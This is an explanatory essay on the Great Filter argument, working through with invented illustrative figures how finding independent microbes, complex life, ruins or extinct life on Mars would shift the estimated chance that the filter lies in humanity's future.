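# What finding extraterrestrial life would tell us about the location of the Great Filter

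## What is the Great Filter, and why would alien microbes bear on it?

The Great Filter is whatever stops almost all dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads among the stars. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term in 1996 and explained his reasoning at length in *The Great Filter* (1998). Nobody has observed a sign of an extraterrestrial civilization, although the universe holds an enormous number of places where one could have begun. Hanson argued that some step between chemistry and star travel must therefore be very improbable. Humanity has already passed that step if it comes early, say at the origin of life, but has yet to face it if it comes late. Hanson, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Where Are They?* (2008), came to the counterintuitive conclusion that finding even bacteria on another world would be a bad sign for humanity's future.

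### The silence

The absence of any observed sign of extraterrestrial civilizations is called "the Great Silence", and it includes more than missing radio signals. Hanson argued that people would know by now if aliens had settled the Earth in any numbers or rebuilt most of the asteroid belt, and nobody has taken Jupiter or the Sun apart. Farther out, astronomers can explain stars and galaxies very well as lifeless physical objects. The radio search, known as SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), had run for nearly fifty years without a detection when Bostrom wrote, and *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) still starts from the lack of detections. The puzzle is often named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his lunch companions in 1950 where everybody was.

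The lack of any sign of aliens is puzzling only if we have reason to expect one, and one reason is the number of stars. ESA's *How many stars are there in the Universe?* multiplies the 10¹¹ to 10¹² stars in the Milky Way by a similar number of galaxies and gets 10²² to 10²⁴. Bostrom used the low end of that range, 10²².

The other reason is time. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. Bostrom estimated how quickly it could be crossed by self-replicating probes, machines that land somewhere, mine the local rock, build copies of themselves and send them on. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, including stops for construction. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they might need twenty million years, which is less than half a percent of the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years. Behroozi and Peeples, in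 *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (2015), estimated that 80% of the Earth-like planets that now exist formed before the Solar System, so any life on most of them would also have had a head start.

There is reason to expect that some civilizations able to travel between stars would do so. Life on Earth has spread to nearly every place that can support it, and most of the matter and energy that a growing society could use lies off its home planet. Bostrom added that a single civilization that expanded would fill the galaxy even if a thousand others stayed home. In this report, an expanding civilization is one that spreads between stars or galaxies and visibly alters what it occupies. We have seen no sign of one, which suggests that there has been none within view. Each step in this reasoning is disputed. For instance, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the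 Fermi Paradox* (2018) that an empty universe is unsurprising once scientific uncertainty is properly taken into account.

### Nine steps, eight of them taken

Hanson laid out his best guess at the road from dead matter to an expanding civilization. With a few words of explanation added, it runs:

1. the right kind of star system, with organic (carbon-based) chemicals in it
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
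3. simple single cells, of the bacterial kind
4. complex single cells, which have a nucleus and other internal structures
5. sexual reproduction
6. organisms built of many cells
7. animals that have big brains and use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. a "colonization explosion", in which a civilization spreads across the visible universe

Humanity is at step 8. The past filter is everything that had to go right for Earth to get there, and the future filter is whatever makes it improbable to get from step 8 to step 9. Both can exist, since the Great Filter may be one very improbable step or several less improbable ones spread across the past and future.

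Hanson warned that the list was incomplete. According to Clark (1996), in a post also titled *The Great Filter*, Hanson's first version had only seven stages, and he later added the star system and sexual reproduction. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still uses the nine-stage list.

Specialists have plausible accounts of every step on the list. Biologists describe how cells arose, grew complex and joined into bodies, and technological optimists describe how people will one day settle other planets and then other stars. Hanson pointed out that these accounts cannot all be right, because together they predict a sky full of visible activity, which we don't see. Either some past step was much harder than it looks, or going beyond the human stage is nearly impossible. Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps.

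### Putting numbers on the filter

Nine steps are awkward to calculate with. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, packed them into four quantities:

- N is the number of potentially habitable planets in the observable universe.
- r is the chance that one such planet develops simple life.
- s is the chance that simple life, once there, leads to a civilization like humanity's.
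- q is the chance that such a civilization becomes an expanding one.

Roughly, r covers steps 2 and 3, s covers steps 4 to 8, and q covers step 9. N accounts for step 1 because it counts only planets that have passed it.

Multiplying the three chances gives rsq, the chance that a given habitable planet produces an expanding civilization. Multiplying rsq by N gives the number of expanding civilizations we should expect to find. If N is 10²² and rsq is one in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸), for example, there should be about ten thousand, but astronomers see none.

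If each planet's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that none of the N planets produces an expanding civilization is (1 − rsq)^N, which is very nearly e^(−Nrsq) when rsq is tiny. When the expected number, Nrsq, is 1, that chance is 37%, so seeing none would be no surprise. The chance falls below 1% when Nrsq is 5, and to about one in 20,000 when it is 10. Seeing none is therefore evidence against values of Nrsq much above 1. With 10²² planets, this means rsq can be no more than about one in 10²², which is where the figure of 10⁻²² comes from. The true value could be far lower. Verendel and Häggström call the relation a plausible conjecture, since it assumes that the silence reflects a real absence of expanding civilizations.

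The value of N is debatable. A count of 10²² assumes about one habitable planet per star, which is generous. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) estimates that there are about 5 × 10²⁰ rocky planets, nearly all of them around small red stars. *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (Lapi, Boco and colleagues, 2024) estimates about 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, of which only about 10¹⁸ are habitable. Both papers count only planets on our past light cone, meaning planets as they were when the light now reaching Earth left them. This is the right population because we could not yet see a civilization that arose in a distant galaxy after that moment.

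If N is 10¹⁸, the ceiling on rsq rises to 10⁻¹⁸, but a chance of one in a billion billion still needs an explanation. If we start from 10²² stars instead, the missing factor of ten thousand is included in Hanson's first step, the right star system. The round figure of 10²² is good enough for what follows.

The silence limits only the product of the three factors, so we can't tell from it which factor is small. The factors in each row below multiply to 10⁻²², so every row fits an empty sky equally well. The numbers are invented for illustration.

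| Where the difficulty lies | r | s | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting life started | 10⁻²² | 1 | 1 |
| Getting from microbes to a civilization | 1 | 10⁻²² | 1 |
| Getting from a civilization to the stars | 1 | 1 | 10⁻²² |
| A share at every stage | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |

The rows imply very different prospects for humanity, because r and s describe hurdles that Earth has already cleared, while q describes what comes next. Expansion is certain in the first two rows, virtually impossible in the third, and has a one-in-a-million chance in the last. In the September message *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) put the odds of passing a filter that lies wholly ahead at one in 10²⁰ and called the prospect "truly terrifying".

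No single step in the filter has to be that difficult. Hanson counted about nine hard biological steps, then added two more requirements: a suitable planet, and humanity not destroying itself soon. If the chance of passing each of these eleven steps is one in a hundred, the overall chance is 100⁻¹¹, or 10⁻²². One rare step may not be enough to explain the filter. If life starts on only one planet per galaxy, and there are 10¹¹ galaxies with 10¹¹ planets each, then r is 10⁻¹¹, and s and q together must still account for another factor of a hundred billion.

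### How evidence should move an estimate

The silence does not show which factor is small, so other evidence is needed to identify it. The claim about alien microbes concerns how such evidence should change a probability, and the standard way to work that out is Bayesian updating.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her neighbours have gone on holiday. That is her prior, the probability she gives the hypothesis before seeing the new evidence. Then she notices three days' worth of post on their doorstep. She estimates this would happen 60% of the time if they were away and 5% of the time if they were at home. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other. In this case it is 60 divided by 5, or 12.

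She can find her new estimate by imagining 100 occasions like this one. The neighbours are away on 20 of them, and post piles up on 12 of those. They are at home on the other 80, and post piles up on 4 of those. So the neighbours are away on 12 of the 16 occasions with a pile, which makes her posterior, the probability after the evidence, 75%. The calculation is shorter using odds, since prior odds of 1 to 4, multiplied by 12, give posterior odds of 3 to 1.

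If the post had been just as likely to pile up while the neighbours were at home, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and she would have learned nothing from the pile, however striking it was. Her conclusion also depends on her prior. If she had started with a 1% probability that they were away, the same pile would have raised it only to about 11%.

The competing hypotheses about the filter divide the improbability differently among r, s and q, and the evidence is a discovery of life beyond Earth. Finding microbes nearby would be extremely unlikely if r were 10⁻²², but unsurprising if r were large.

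### The thesis and where it came from

The thesis is that finding life of independent origin, which shares no ancestor with life on Earth, would make it less likely that the Great Filter lies at the start of life and more likely that it lies in humanity's future. On this view, the further that life had progressed along Hanson's list, the worse the news would be.

In the 1998 essay, Hanson wrote that evidence of extraterrestrials "is likely bad (though valuable) news", valuable because a warning might lead people to take more care. Ten years later Bostrom, who credited the idea to Hanson, wrote about the search for life itself. He hoped that Mars probes would find nothing, writing that "dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit". Both claimed that a discovery should raise our estimate of the chance that humanity is doomed, not that it would prove we are.

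The Great Filter argument was first announced during a discussion of possible life on Mars. In August 1996 a NASA-funded team reported possible microscopic fossils in a Martian meteorite. The agency's release, *Meteorite Yields Evidence of Primitive Life on Early Mars*, dated the supposed organisms to more than 3.6 billion years ago. Most specialists now doubt that the features are biological, but at the time the report set off a discussion on an internet mailing list. On 8 August Hanson (1996), in *Mars life implications*, wondered whether life had evolved slowly somewhere else and then come to the Solar System. The next day, feeling that he had not explained himself, he announced a short paper he had written that morning. His message, *Re: Mars life implications* (1996), contains the first abstract of "The Great Filter". Four days later a reader who signed himself Niklas Bostrom replied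 in *Re: The great filter* (Bostrom, 1996). He asked what could block the conclusion that humanity's far future was probably doomed if life had arisen separately on Earth and on Mars. He allowed that a severe filter at some later stage of evolution might do so, but doubted that it could be strong enough.

Hanson kept a passage on the meteorite in the 1998 version of the essay. He wrote that if Mars once had single-celled life, and that life was different enough from Earth's to suggest a separate origin, then all the steps from dead matter around a suitable star to simple cells must be fairly easy, unless the two planets shared some unusual environment. Anyone hopeful about the future would then have to hope that one of the other past steps was hard.

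## Why would finding microbes make a later filter more likely?

Hanson's comment on the Martian meteorite is a short version of an argument with four premises:

1. Almost no planet gives rise to an expanding civilization, because there is no sign of one anywhere.
2. If life began independently on a second world close to Earth, then starting life is not very improbable.
3. The improbability must therefore lie in later steps, either between simple life and humanity or between humanity and the stars.
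4. Finding microbes gives us no reason to favour one of those two stretches over the other.

The conclusion is that the filter is more likely to lie in our future than it seemed before the find.

Because we have detected no other civilizations, the product rsq must be at most about 10⁻²², even if we find microbes on Mars. Finding them would raise our estimate of r, the chance that life starts, so we would have to lower our estimate of s or q to keep the product within this limit. Without the limit, we would simply expect more civilizations in the sky, and the microbes would have no bearing on humanity's prospects.

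Finding microbes would raise r if they came from a second origin of life. Bostrom reasoned that if life arose twice in our solar system, it must have arisen millions of times across the galaxy. Life on Earth can't show that life starts easily, because anyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where life did start, even if that happened on only one planet in 10²². Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. It would not apply to a separate origin on Mars, because our existence doesn't depend on life having arisen there. Microbes that had crossed between the planets on a rock would not count, because they would share our origin.

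The conclusion also depends on the fourth premise, which usually goes unstated. Without it, someone could accept the other three and still place all the improbability between simple life and humanity. The microbes might even support that view if Mars had stayed warm and wet for four billion years and its life had never got past single cells. But Mars dried out long ago, so no hard step is needed to explain why its life stayed single-celled.

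### An example with three places

If the whole filter lies in one stretch and we don't know which, we could assign a probability of 40% to the origin of life, 40% to the steps from simple life to humanity (the "middle steps") and 20% to the future. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

Now a probe finds microbes of independent origin on Mars. If the origin of life were the filter, the chance of this would be around 10⁻²², so we can cross that possibility out. The middle steps and the future had 60% between them, and one of them must hold the filter, so their shares have to grow until they add up to 100%. The future's share becomes 0.20/0.60, or 33%. In general:

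new future share = old future share / (1 − share removed)

In this example, a past filter remains more likely than a future one even after the find. Beforehand, the filter was twice as likely to lie in the middle steps as in the future, and it still is afterward, at 67% to 33%. The probability of a future filter rises only because fewer possible locations remain.

### Can the news ever be good?

Our current estimate of the future share must equal the average of the estimates we might hold after new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. If we knew that tomorrow's news would make us more pessimistic whatever it was, we ought to be more pessimistic today. An obvious objection is that the argument seems to break this rule, which would be a serious fault. Finding microbes would raise the future share, and so would finding fossil fish, so apparently the share can only go up.

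Finding microbes on Mars would make a later filter more likely, while a search that found nothing would make it slightly less likely. Suppose Mars would hold life 30% of the time if life starts easily, and never if it doesn't. Imagine 100 universes that match the prior, so that the filter lies in the future in 20 of them. Mars has life in 6 of those 20 and is sterile in 14. The origin of life is the filter in 40 others, and Mars is sterile in all 40. The middle steps are the filter in the remaining 40, and Mars has life in 12 and is sterile in 28. In total, Mars has life in 18 universes, and the filter lies in the future in 6 of them, or 33%. Mars is sterile in the other 82, and the filter lies in the future in 14 of them, or 17%, compared with 20% before the search.

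| Where the filter lies | Before the search | Mars has life | Mars is sterile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 40% | 0% | 49% |
| Middle steps | 40% | 67% | 34% |
| Future | 20% | 33% | 17% |

The chance of finding life is 18% and the chance of finding none is 82%. Weighting 33% and 17% by those chances gives 20%, the probability we started with.

Finding life on Mars raises the future share by 13 points, while finding none lowers it by only 3, because finding none was much more likely to begin with. Bostrom wrote that a barren Mars would give "some grounds for hope", but on these figures the grounds are slight. They would be stronger if we had good reason to expect life on Mars whenever life starts easily. If that chance were 90% instead of 30%, a sterile Mars would cut the future share to about 4%. If it were 1%, the share would hardly move. Finding life gives a future share of 33%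 in every case, because the chance we assumed cancels out of the calculation.

### What decides the size of the shift

The probability of a future filter after we find life depends on how much probability the find removes from other explanations and how likely a future filter already seemed. Removing 40% multiplies the probability of a future filter by 1.67. Removing 5% multiplies it by only 1.05, so someone who gave the origin of life 5% and a future filter 20% would end at 21% for a future filter. Removing 90% multiplies it by ten, so someone who was almost sure that the origin of life explained the silence, and gave a future filter just 1%, would end at 10%.

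So the discovery would most change the views of people who had relied on life being hard to start. People who already believed that life starts easily would learn little, because they had already ruled out most of the possibilities it would eliminate. Their main evidence is how soon life appeared on Earth.

### Life's early start on Earth

Life existed on Earth within a few hundred million years of the first oceans, but this may be weak evidence that life starts easily, because observers might see an early start even if it doesn't. The brightening Sun may end Earth's biosphere in about 0.9 billion years. If evolution always needs roughly the 3.7 billion years it has had since the Greenland fossils formed, observers could evolve here only if life began early.

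Kipping (2025) allows for this in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. He compares a fast origin of life from non-living matter (abiogenesis) with a slow one, using a method from his paper *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020). The odds in favour of a fast origin are at least T/2t, where T is the lifespan of the biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life.

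If life and intelligence are both slow to arise, only rare planets produce both. Life can begin at many different times on those planets, but it more often begins early, because an early start leaves more time for intelligence to evolve. It begins within the first 204 million years on about 7.7% of them. If the origin of life is fast, that share is practically 100%. Dividing 100% by 7.7% gives odds of 13 to 1 in favor of a fast origin.

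The odds then depend on the date of the earliest evidence of life. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) gives the age of the oldest undisputed microfossils as 3.465 billion years. Kipping uses three earlier dates, the third of which is a recent genetic estimate for the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all present life descends. The final column of the table shows the result of applying each set of odds to the 40-40-20 prior, assuming that the prior doesn't already account for life's early start.

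| Earliest evidence of life | Billion years ago | Odds for a fast origin | Future share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils, Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 | 27% |
| Layered microbial structures, Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 | 28% |
| Carbon traces in a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 | 31% |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 | 32% |

If the last row is right, evidence from Earth's rocks and genes has already raised the future share from 20% to 32%, and finding microbes on Mars could raise it by only another percentage point or two.

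Kipping calls odds of 13 to 1 strong evidence because they pass the usual threshold of 10 to 1, and he finds that the odds stay above 11 to 1 however long the biosphere lasts. But he warns that the genetic date may be wrong, and that Earth-like conditions may be very rare, in which case life could start quickly on suitable planets and still start on very few planets overall. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the young Earth as a typical lifeless planet. Starting from equal priors, it gives a fast origin a probability above 91%. Bostrom's objection applies to this reasoning, because we could never have found ourselves on a planet that stayed lifeless.

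Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also find that life's early start does not rule out the possibility that life is very rare. If the origin of life is so slow that it hardly ever happens in a planet's lifetime, then on the few planets where it does happen, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the available time. An early date therefore counts against a slow origin by a modest factor, which is the same whether the chance of life starting on a planet in its lifetime is one in a thousand or one in 10²². Someone who began by thinking a slow origin overwhelmingly likely could accept that the evidence counts against it by 13 to 1 and keep much the same view.

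If r were 10⁻²², the chance of life starting independently on Mars would be about 10⁻²², compared with 30% in the example where life starts easily. Finding such life would therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 3 × 10²¹, which would overwhelm almost any prior. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) made the same comparison without the numbers. They found that conclusions drawn from life's early start on Earth depend largely on the choice of prior, and that a single independent origin would be much stronger evidence that life is not extremely rare.

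### Which past steps could be the hard one?

If the origin of life is easy, an optimist needs a hard step somewhere between simple life and humanity. Bostrom offered two tests for such a step. It should have happened only once, and it should have taken a very long time after its prerequisites were in place. Sight, flight and limbs fail the first test because each evolved several times. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* is a weak candidate on the second because it was quick. His best example is the eukaryotic cell, the complex kind with a nucleus, from which all animals and plants descend. It took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler cells and, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once. Bostrom also thought that the origin of life passed both tests, but he wrote before the 4.2-billion-year date, which leaves a much shorter delay.

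A long delay can help identify a hard step but can't show how hard it was. Hanson explained why with the example of a burglar who has one hour to open five locks, in order, by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He will almost certainly fail, but in the rare cases where he succeeds, the last two locks take an average of 0.24 hours each, even though one is ten times harder than the other. The extra difficulty makes success within the hour less likely, but it doesn't make the lock take longer in the cases where he succeeds. Similarly, a delay of 1.8 billion years would look much the same whether eukaryotes arise on one inhabited planet in a hundred or one in 10²⁰.

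The physicist Brandon Carter started this line of thought in 1983. He noticed that humans took a time comparable to the Sun's lifespan to evolve, although nothing obvious connects the two. If intelligence normally evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. But if it normally takes far longer than a planet has, the few successes will tend to come late, as ours did. Carter concluded that our ancestors had passed one or more hard steps, which are steps that usually take longer than the time available.

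### Were the middle steps hard at all?

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reviews the hard steps proposed in eight earlier studies and argues that none of the five most often proposed need have been improbable. The table gives the number of studies that proposed each of the five, and an explanation other than improbability for why it seems to have happened only once.

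| Candidate | Studies (of 8) | Why it might look unique without being improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 | Life may have begun several times, with one line surviving |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 | The first microbes to manage it may have crowded out later ones |
| Eukaryotic cells | 6 | Similar mergers of simpler cells may have died out |
| Animals with many cells | 4 | Early animals may have filled the available niches |
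| *Homo sapiens* | 8 | Humans may have driven similar species to extinction |

Some of these explanations assume that evidence has been lost. Mills and colleagues give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago. The ancestors of plants had done the same thing more than a billion years ago, and many biologists had thought it happened only that once. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that the step had happened twice.

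In other explanations, existing life prevented later origins. For instance, life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to get started, and some of its descendants then added oxygen to it. A second origin might therefore be impossible on Earth today even if the first was easy.

Mills and colleagues also attribute the long delays largely to oxygen. Eukaryotes need some oxygen, but the atmosphere held at most traces of it for about the first half of Earth's history. Humans need more than half of today's level, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. On this account, humans evolved late because Earth could not have supported them earlier. Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to Carter's model, not to have disproved it.

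Their alternative becomes much more worrying if we also find microbes. Suppose we accept it enough to halve the weight on the middle steps, so that the early steps, the middle steps and the future have weights of 40, 20 and 20. The future's share is then 25% before any discovery and 50% after we find life that arose independently on Mars. If we dropped the middle steps altogether, the same find would leave the future as the only place for the filter. The easier the middle steps were, the more of the probability removed from the early steps goes to the future.

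Mills and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They describe Carter's model as something "on which the Great Filter depends", and think their criticisms of the model weaken the case for a filter. That does not follow, because Hanson's argument starts from the silence, which needs explaining whether or not any past step was hard. Their better reply is that most SETI researchers do not find the lack of signals puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. This challenges the first premise, though it explains the absence of radio signals better than the absence of civilizations that rebuild whole galaxies. Mills and colleagues also allow that the hard part may have been geological. A planet might need the right mass or chemistry for oxygen to build up, and if few planets have it, there could be a severe past filter without any improbable step in evolution.

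*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) extends Carter's model to include the planet's slow responses to the hard steps. In the basic model, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, and the more there are, the later the last one comes. Humans appeared more than three-quarters of the way through Earth's habitable period, which suggests three to six hard steps. But the planet took hundreds of millions of years to respond to some of them. Oxygen, for example, built up long after microbes first released it. Once Watson includes such delays, two or three hard steps are enough to explain when humans appeared. He names oxygen-releasing photosynthesis as a good candidate and eukaryotes as a possible one, and doubts that the origin of life was a hard step.

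If Watson is right, finding microbes on Mars would barely raise the odds of a filter ahead of us, since he already expects simple life to be common and places the hard steps after it. But three hard steps could account for a filter of 10⁻²² only if each had a chance of about one in 20 million, and we can't tell from their timing whether they were anywhere near that hard.

### When several steps share the filter

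The three-place example assumes that the whole filter lies in one stretch. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) applies the argument to several hard steps as well as to one. With several, the discovery changes how hard the remaining steps must be. Suppose we had thought that r and s were each 10⁻⁸ and q was 10⁻⁶, and then life on Mars showed that r was close to 1. For the product of all three to stay the same, s and q together would have to fall by a factor of 100 million. If they shared the drop equally, s would fall to 10⁻¹² and q to 10⁻¹⁰, and humanity's chance of expanding would go from one in a million to one in ten billion.

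The change is much smaller if the filter is spread over many steps. In Hanson's example of eleven steps, each has a one in a hundred chance of success. If the origin of life turned out to be easy, the other ten, including humanity's own survival, would need to average about one in 158 to produce the same total filter. Our chance of surviving would drop from 1% to about 0.6%.

The silence sets only an upper limit on the product of r, s and q, but both calculations assume that a larger r must be offset by a smaller s or q. If r and s were both 10⁻²², either alone would explain the silence. Finding microbes would rule out r as an explanation, but s would still be enough, so q could have any value. How much weight such cases deserve depends on how widely we spread our prior over the possible values of r, s and q.

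## Would complex life, ruins or a signal be worse news than microbes?

Finding more advanced life would generally be worse news than finding microbes, because it would show that more of the steps behind us are easy. Bostrom ranked possible finds on Mars accordingly. Extinct bacteria or algae would be bad news, the remains of a trilobite or a small mammal would be very bad, and fossils of a vertebrate-like creature would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover". He didn't rank ruins or signals, but they would show that even more of those steps are easy.

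The example with three places gave the middle steps a total of 40%. To rank the finds, we can divide that into 20% for complex cells, 10% for animals and 10% for tool-using intelligence. The origin of life keeps its 40% and the future its 20%. These figures are still invented. For each find, we cross out the steps that life there has already passed, as we did for microbes. The last column of the table is for an optimist who gives the future only 2% and divides the other 98% among the earlier steps in the same proportions.

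| What we find | Past steps it clears | Future share, starting from 20% | Future share, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes | Origin of life | 33% | 4% |
| Complex cells | Origin of life, complex cells | 50% | 8% |
| Animals | All but tool-using intelligence | 67% | 14% |
| Tool users or their ruins | All | 100% | 100% |
| A living civilization that has not expanded | All | 100% | 100% |
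| An expanding civilization | All, and the future step too | No figure | No figure |

The figures in the table are for life that began independently of ours and was found nearby, where a one-in-10²² fluke is not a serious explanation. There is no figure for an expanding civilization because the example starts from the premise that we see none.

Ruling out the later steps raises the future share by a lot, given how little probability those steps hold. Finding microbes removes 40 percentage points and raises the future share by 13. Finding animals removes only 10 points more than finding complex cells, but it raises the future share by another 17 because so few other explanations are left.

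Bostrom thought that a vertebrate fossil would make it very probable that most of the filter lies ahead. The table puts that probability at 67%, or 14% for the optimist, so his conclusion also depends on assuming that vertebrates evolve into toolmakers fairly easily. Many biologists doubt this. Hanson noted in 1998 that some regard human tool use as an unlikely accident because it evolved only once. In Smithsonian magazine's *We May Never Find Life on Mars*, an astrobiologist agrees that technological intelligence may be rare, but thinks that life can evolve complex cells and animals by several routes, given enough time.

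Someone with that view might give complex cells and animals 5% each and tool-using intelligence 30%. The future share would then be 33% after finding microbes, 36% after complex cells and 40% after animals. Fossil fish would be only slightly worse news than bacteria, but a ruined city would be far worse than either.

### When only one explanation is left

Finding ruins would raise the optimist's probability that the filter is ahead of us from 2% to 100%, and would do the same for someone who had started at one in a million. The example assumes that the whole filter is in one of five places, and ruins rule out all but the last. In practice, the optimist would begin to doubt the example's assumptions.

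For instance, she might have allowed a 2% chance that expanding civilizations exist but astronomers have mistaken their works for natural objects. That leaves 2% for a future filter and 96% for the past steps. Finding microbes would still raise the probability of a future filter to about 4%, so allowing for the astronomers' mistake would hardly change the result. But if she learned of a living civilization at our own stage, she would rule out the past steps, leaving the other two explanations at 50% each. Someone who had started with 20% for a future filter and 2% for the astronomers' mistake would end with 91% for a future filter.

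Spreading the filter over several steps doesn't avoid the problem. If civilizations like ours are common, r and s are both large, and q alone must account for the silence. The more advanced the discovery, the more the conclusion depends on whether the silence is real.

### Extinct life and living life

Verendel and Häggström compare living and extinct life by the chance that a planet produces each. For living life, the chance is r for microbes and rs for a civilization. For extinct life, it is r(1 − s) for microbes that die out without leading to a civilization and rs(1 − q) for a civilization that dies out before expanding. Extinction therefore multiplies the chance by 1 − s for microbes and by 1 − q for a civilization.

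Suppose that if the middle steps are not the filter, one microbial planet in ten goes on to produce a civilization. Then s is 0.1 and 1 − s is 0.9. If the middle steps are the filter, s is practically zero and 1 − s is practically 1, so extinct microbes are slightly more likely in that case. In the running example, the future's weight falls from 20 to 18 while the middle steps keep their 40, so the future's share after the find is 18/58, or 31%, compared with 33% after finding living microbes.

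Finding a civilization's ruins would be worse news than finding it alive. Suppose that if we have misread the sky, nine civilizations in ten expand, so 1 − q is 0.1. If the filter lies ahead, 1 − q is practically 1. Ruins are therefore about ten times as likely with a future filter as with a misread sky. The optimist who put the chance of a future filter at 50% after hearing from a living civilization would have put it at 91% if she had found a dead one instead.

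### Could extinct microbes be good news?

In September 2025, NASA announced the discovery of minerals on Mars that on Earth occur in sediments associated with microbes. Speculative Nonfiction's *Mars Clay Findings Are GOOD* (2025), a blog post written after the announcement, argues that extinct Martian microbes would be good news. The post describes probes that spread across the galaxy and find millions of planets with bacteria or algae, some living and some extinct, but nothing more complex. The blogger argues that we could then celebrate, because the filter would be behind us, but that if the probes found one ruined civilization after another, we should expect the same fate.

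The blogger is right about both surveys, but the first is good news because it covers so many planets. If one microbial planet in ten led to a civilization, there would be essentially no chance of a million all failing, so the survey would show that the middle steps are hard. A single failed planet shows very little, because even at those odds nine in ten would fail.

Whether that single planet is good news depends on what we believed beforehand. Someone who already knew that life starts easily would have ruled out the origin of life as the filter and put the chance that the filter lies ahead of us at 33%. Finding extinct microbes would lower that to 31%, which is slightly good news. For someone who still gave the origin of life a 40% chance of being the filter, the same discovery would raise the chance that it lies ahead from 20% to 31%. That is bad news, because it rules out a reassuring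 explanation of the silence.

Finding extinct microbes would reassure the second person only if s were above one half, meaning that more than half of all microbial planets would produce civilizations if the middle steps were not the filter. That is hard to believe of planets in general and harder to believe of Mars, which lost most of its water early.

The blogger also argues that if life arose on two planets and one of them never got past microbes, there is "a 50% rate of the Great Filter being behind us". This confuses how often planets get stuck with how likely it is that the filter is in the past. If half of all microbial planets got stuck, that would explain only a factor of two out of 10²². The sample is also biased, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet that didn't get stuck.

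A follow-up, Speculative Nonfiction's *More On Mars, and the Great Filter Being Behind Us* (2026), makes a better case. Life appeared quickly on Earth, but the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record, came about 85% of the way through life's history. The blogger infers that the universe is full of worlds with algae, but that almost none have animals. As Hanson's example of the burglar shows, we can't infer how hard a step was from a long delay. Still, anyone who accepts the blogger's inference already thinks that life starts easily, so they would learn almost nothing new from microbes on Mars.

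### Life that dies young

*The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* (Chopra and Lineweaver, 2016) gives a more developed argument that extinct microbes need not worry us. It proposes that life often starts but usually dies out early because its planet doesn't stay habitable.

For roughly the first half billion years, impacts make a rocky planet uninhabitable. Life may start as the impacts die down, but the climate is unstable. Warming puts more water vapour into the air, which traps more heat, and the planet may eventually lose its water, as Venus did. Cooling spreads ice, which reflects more sunlight, and the planet may freeze, as Mars did.

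On Earth today, rock weathering helps to prevent this. It removes carbon dioxide from the air faster when the planet is warm, which cools it again. But weathering needs exposed land, and young planets may have very little. Chopra and Lineweaver cite a model in which only 2–3% of the Earth's surface was dry land 2.5 billion years ago. They suggest that life itself had to steady the climate, for instance by producing and consuming greenhouse gases, and that it rarely evolves the ability to do so in time. They call this ability Gaian regulation, after the Gaia hypothesis that living things help to keep the Earth habitable.

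Under this proposal, the universe is full of microscopic fossils, and we have already passed the step that kills most life. Chopra and Lineweaver conclude that finding extinct life on Mars that arose independently would not be bad news, although finding life still alive there might be.

We can test this by adding early extinction to the running example. Suppose we move all 40% from the origin of life to early extinction, and Mars would have lost its surface life in any case. Finding extinct microbes then rules nothing out, so the future share stays at 20%. Finding living microbes rules out early extinction and raises the future share to 33%. These results match the claim, but only because we had already dismissed a hard origin of life. Chopra and Lineweaver think the evidence for a hard origin is getting weaker, but they still call a hard origin plausible. If we divide the 40% equally between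 the two explanations, extinct microbes raise the future share to 25% and living ones raise it to 33%, so extinct life is still bad news, but less bad than living life.

Finding living microbes deep underground might not rule out early extinction. The early-extinction proposal concerns life on the surface, and a few microbes could survive below ground long after the surface had frozen.

Chopra and Lineweaver list several weaknesses in their own argument. Early continents may have been larger than the model suggests, in which case weathering could have steadied the climate without life. Impacts alone may have killed most early life. And if there are good reasons why regulation evolved on Earth, we might expect it to evolve elsewhere too. They reply that we can explain how the English language developed without expecting to find it on other planets.

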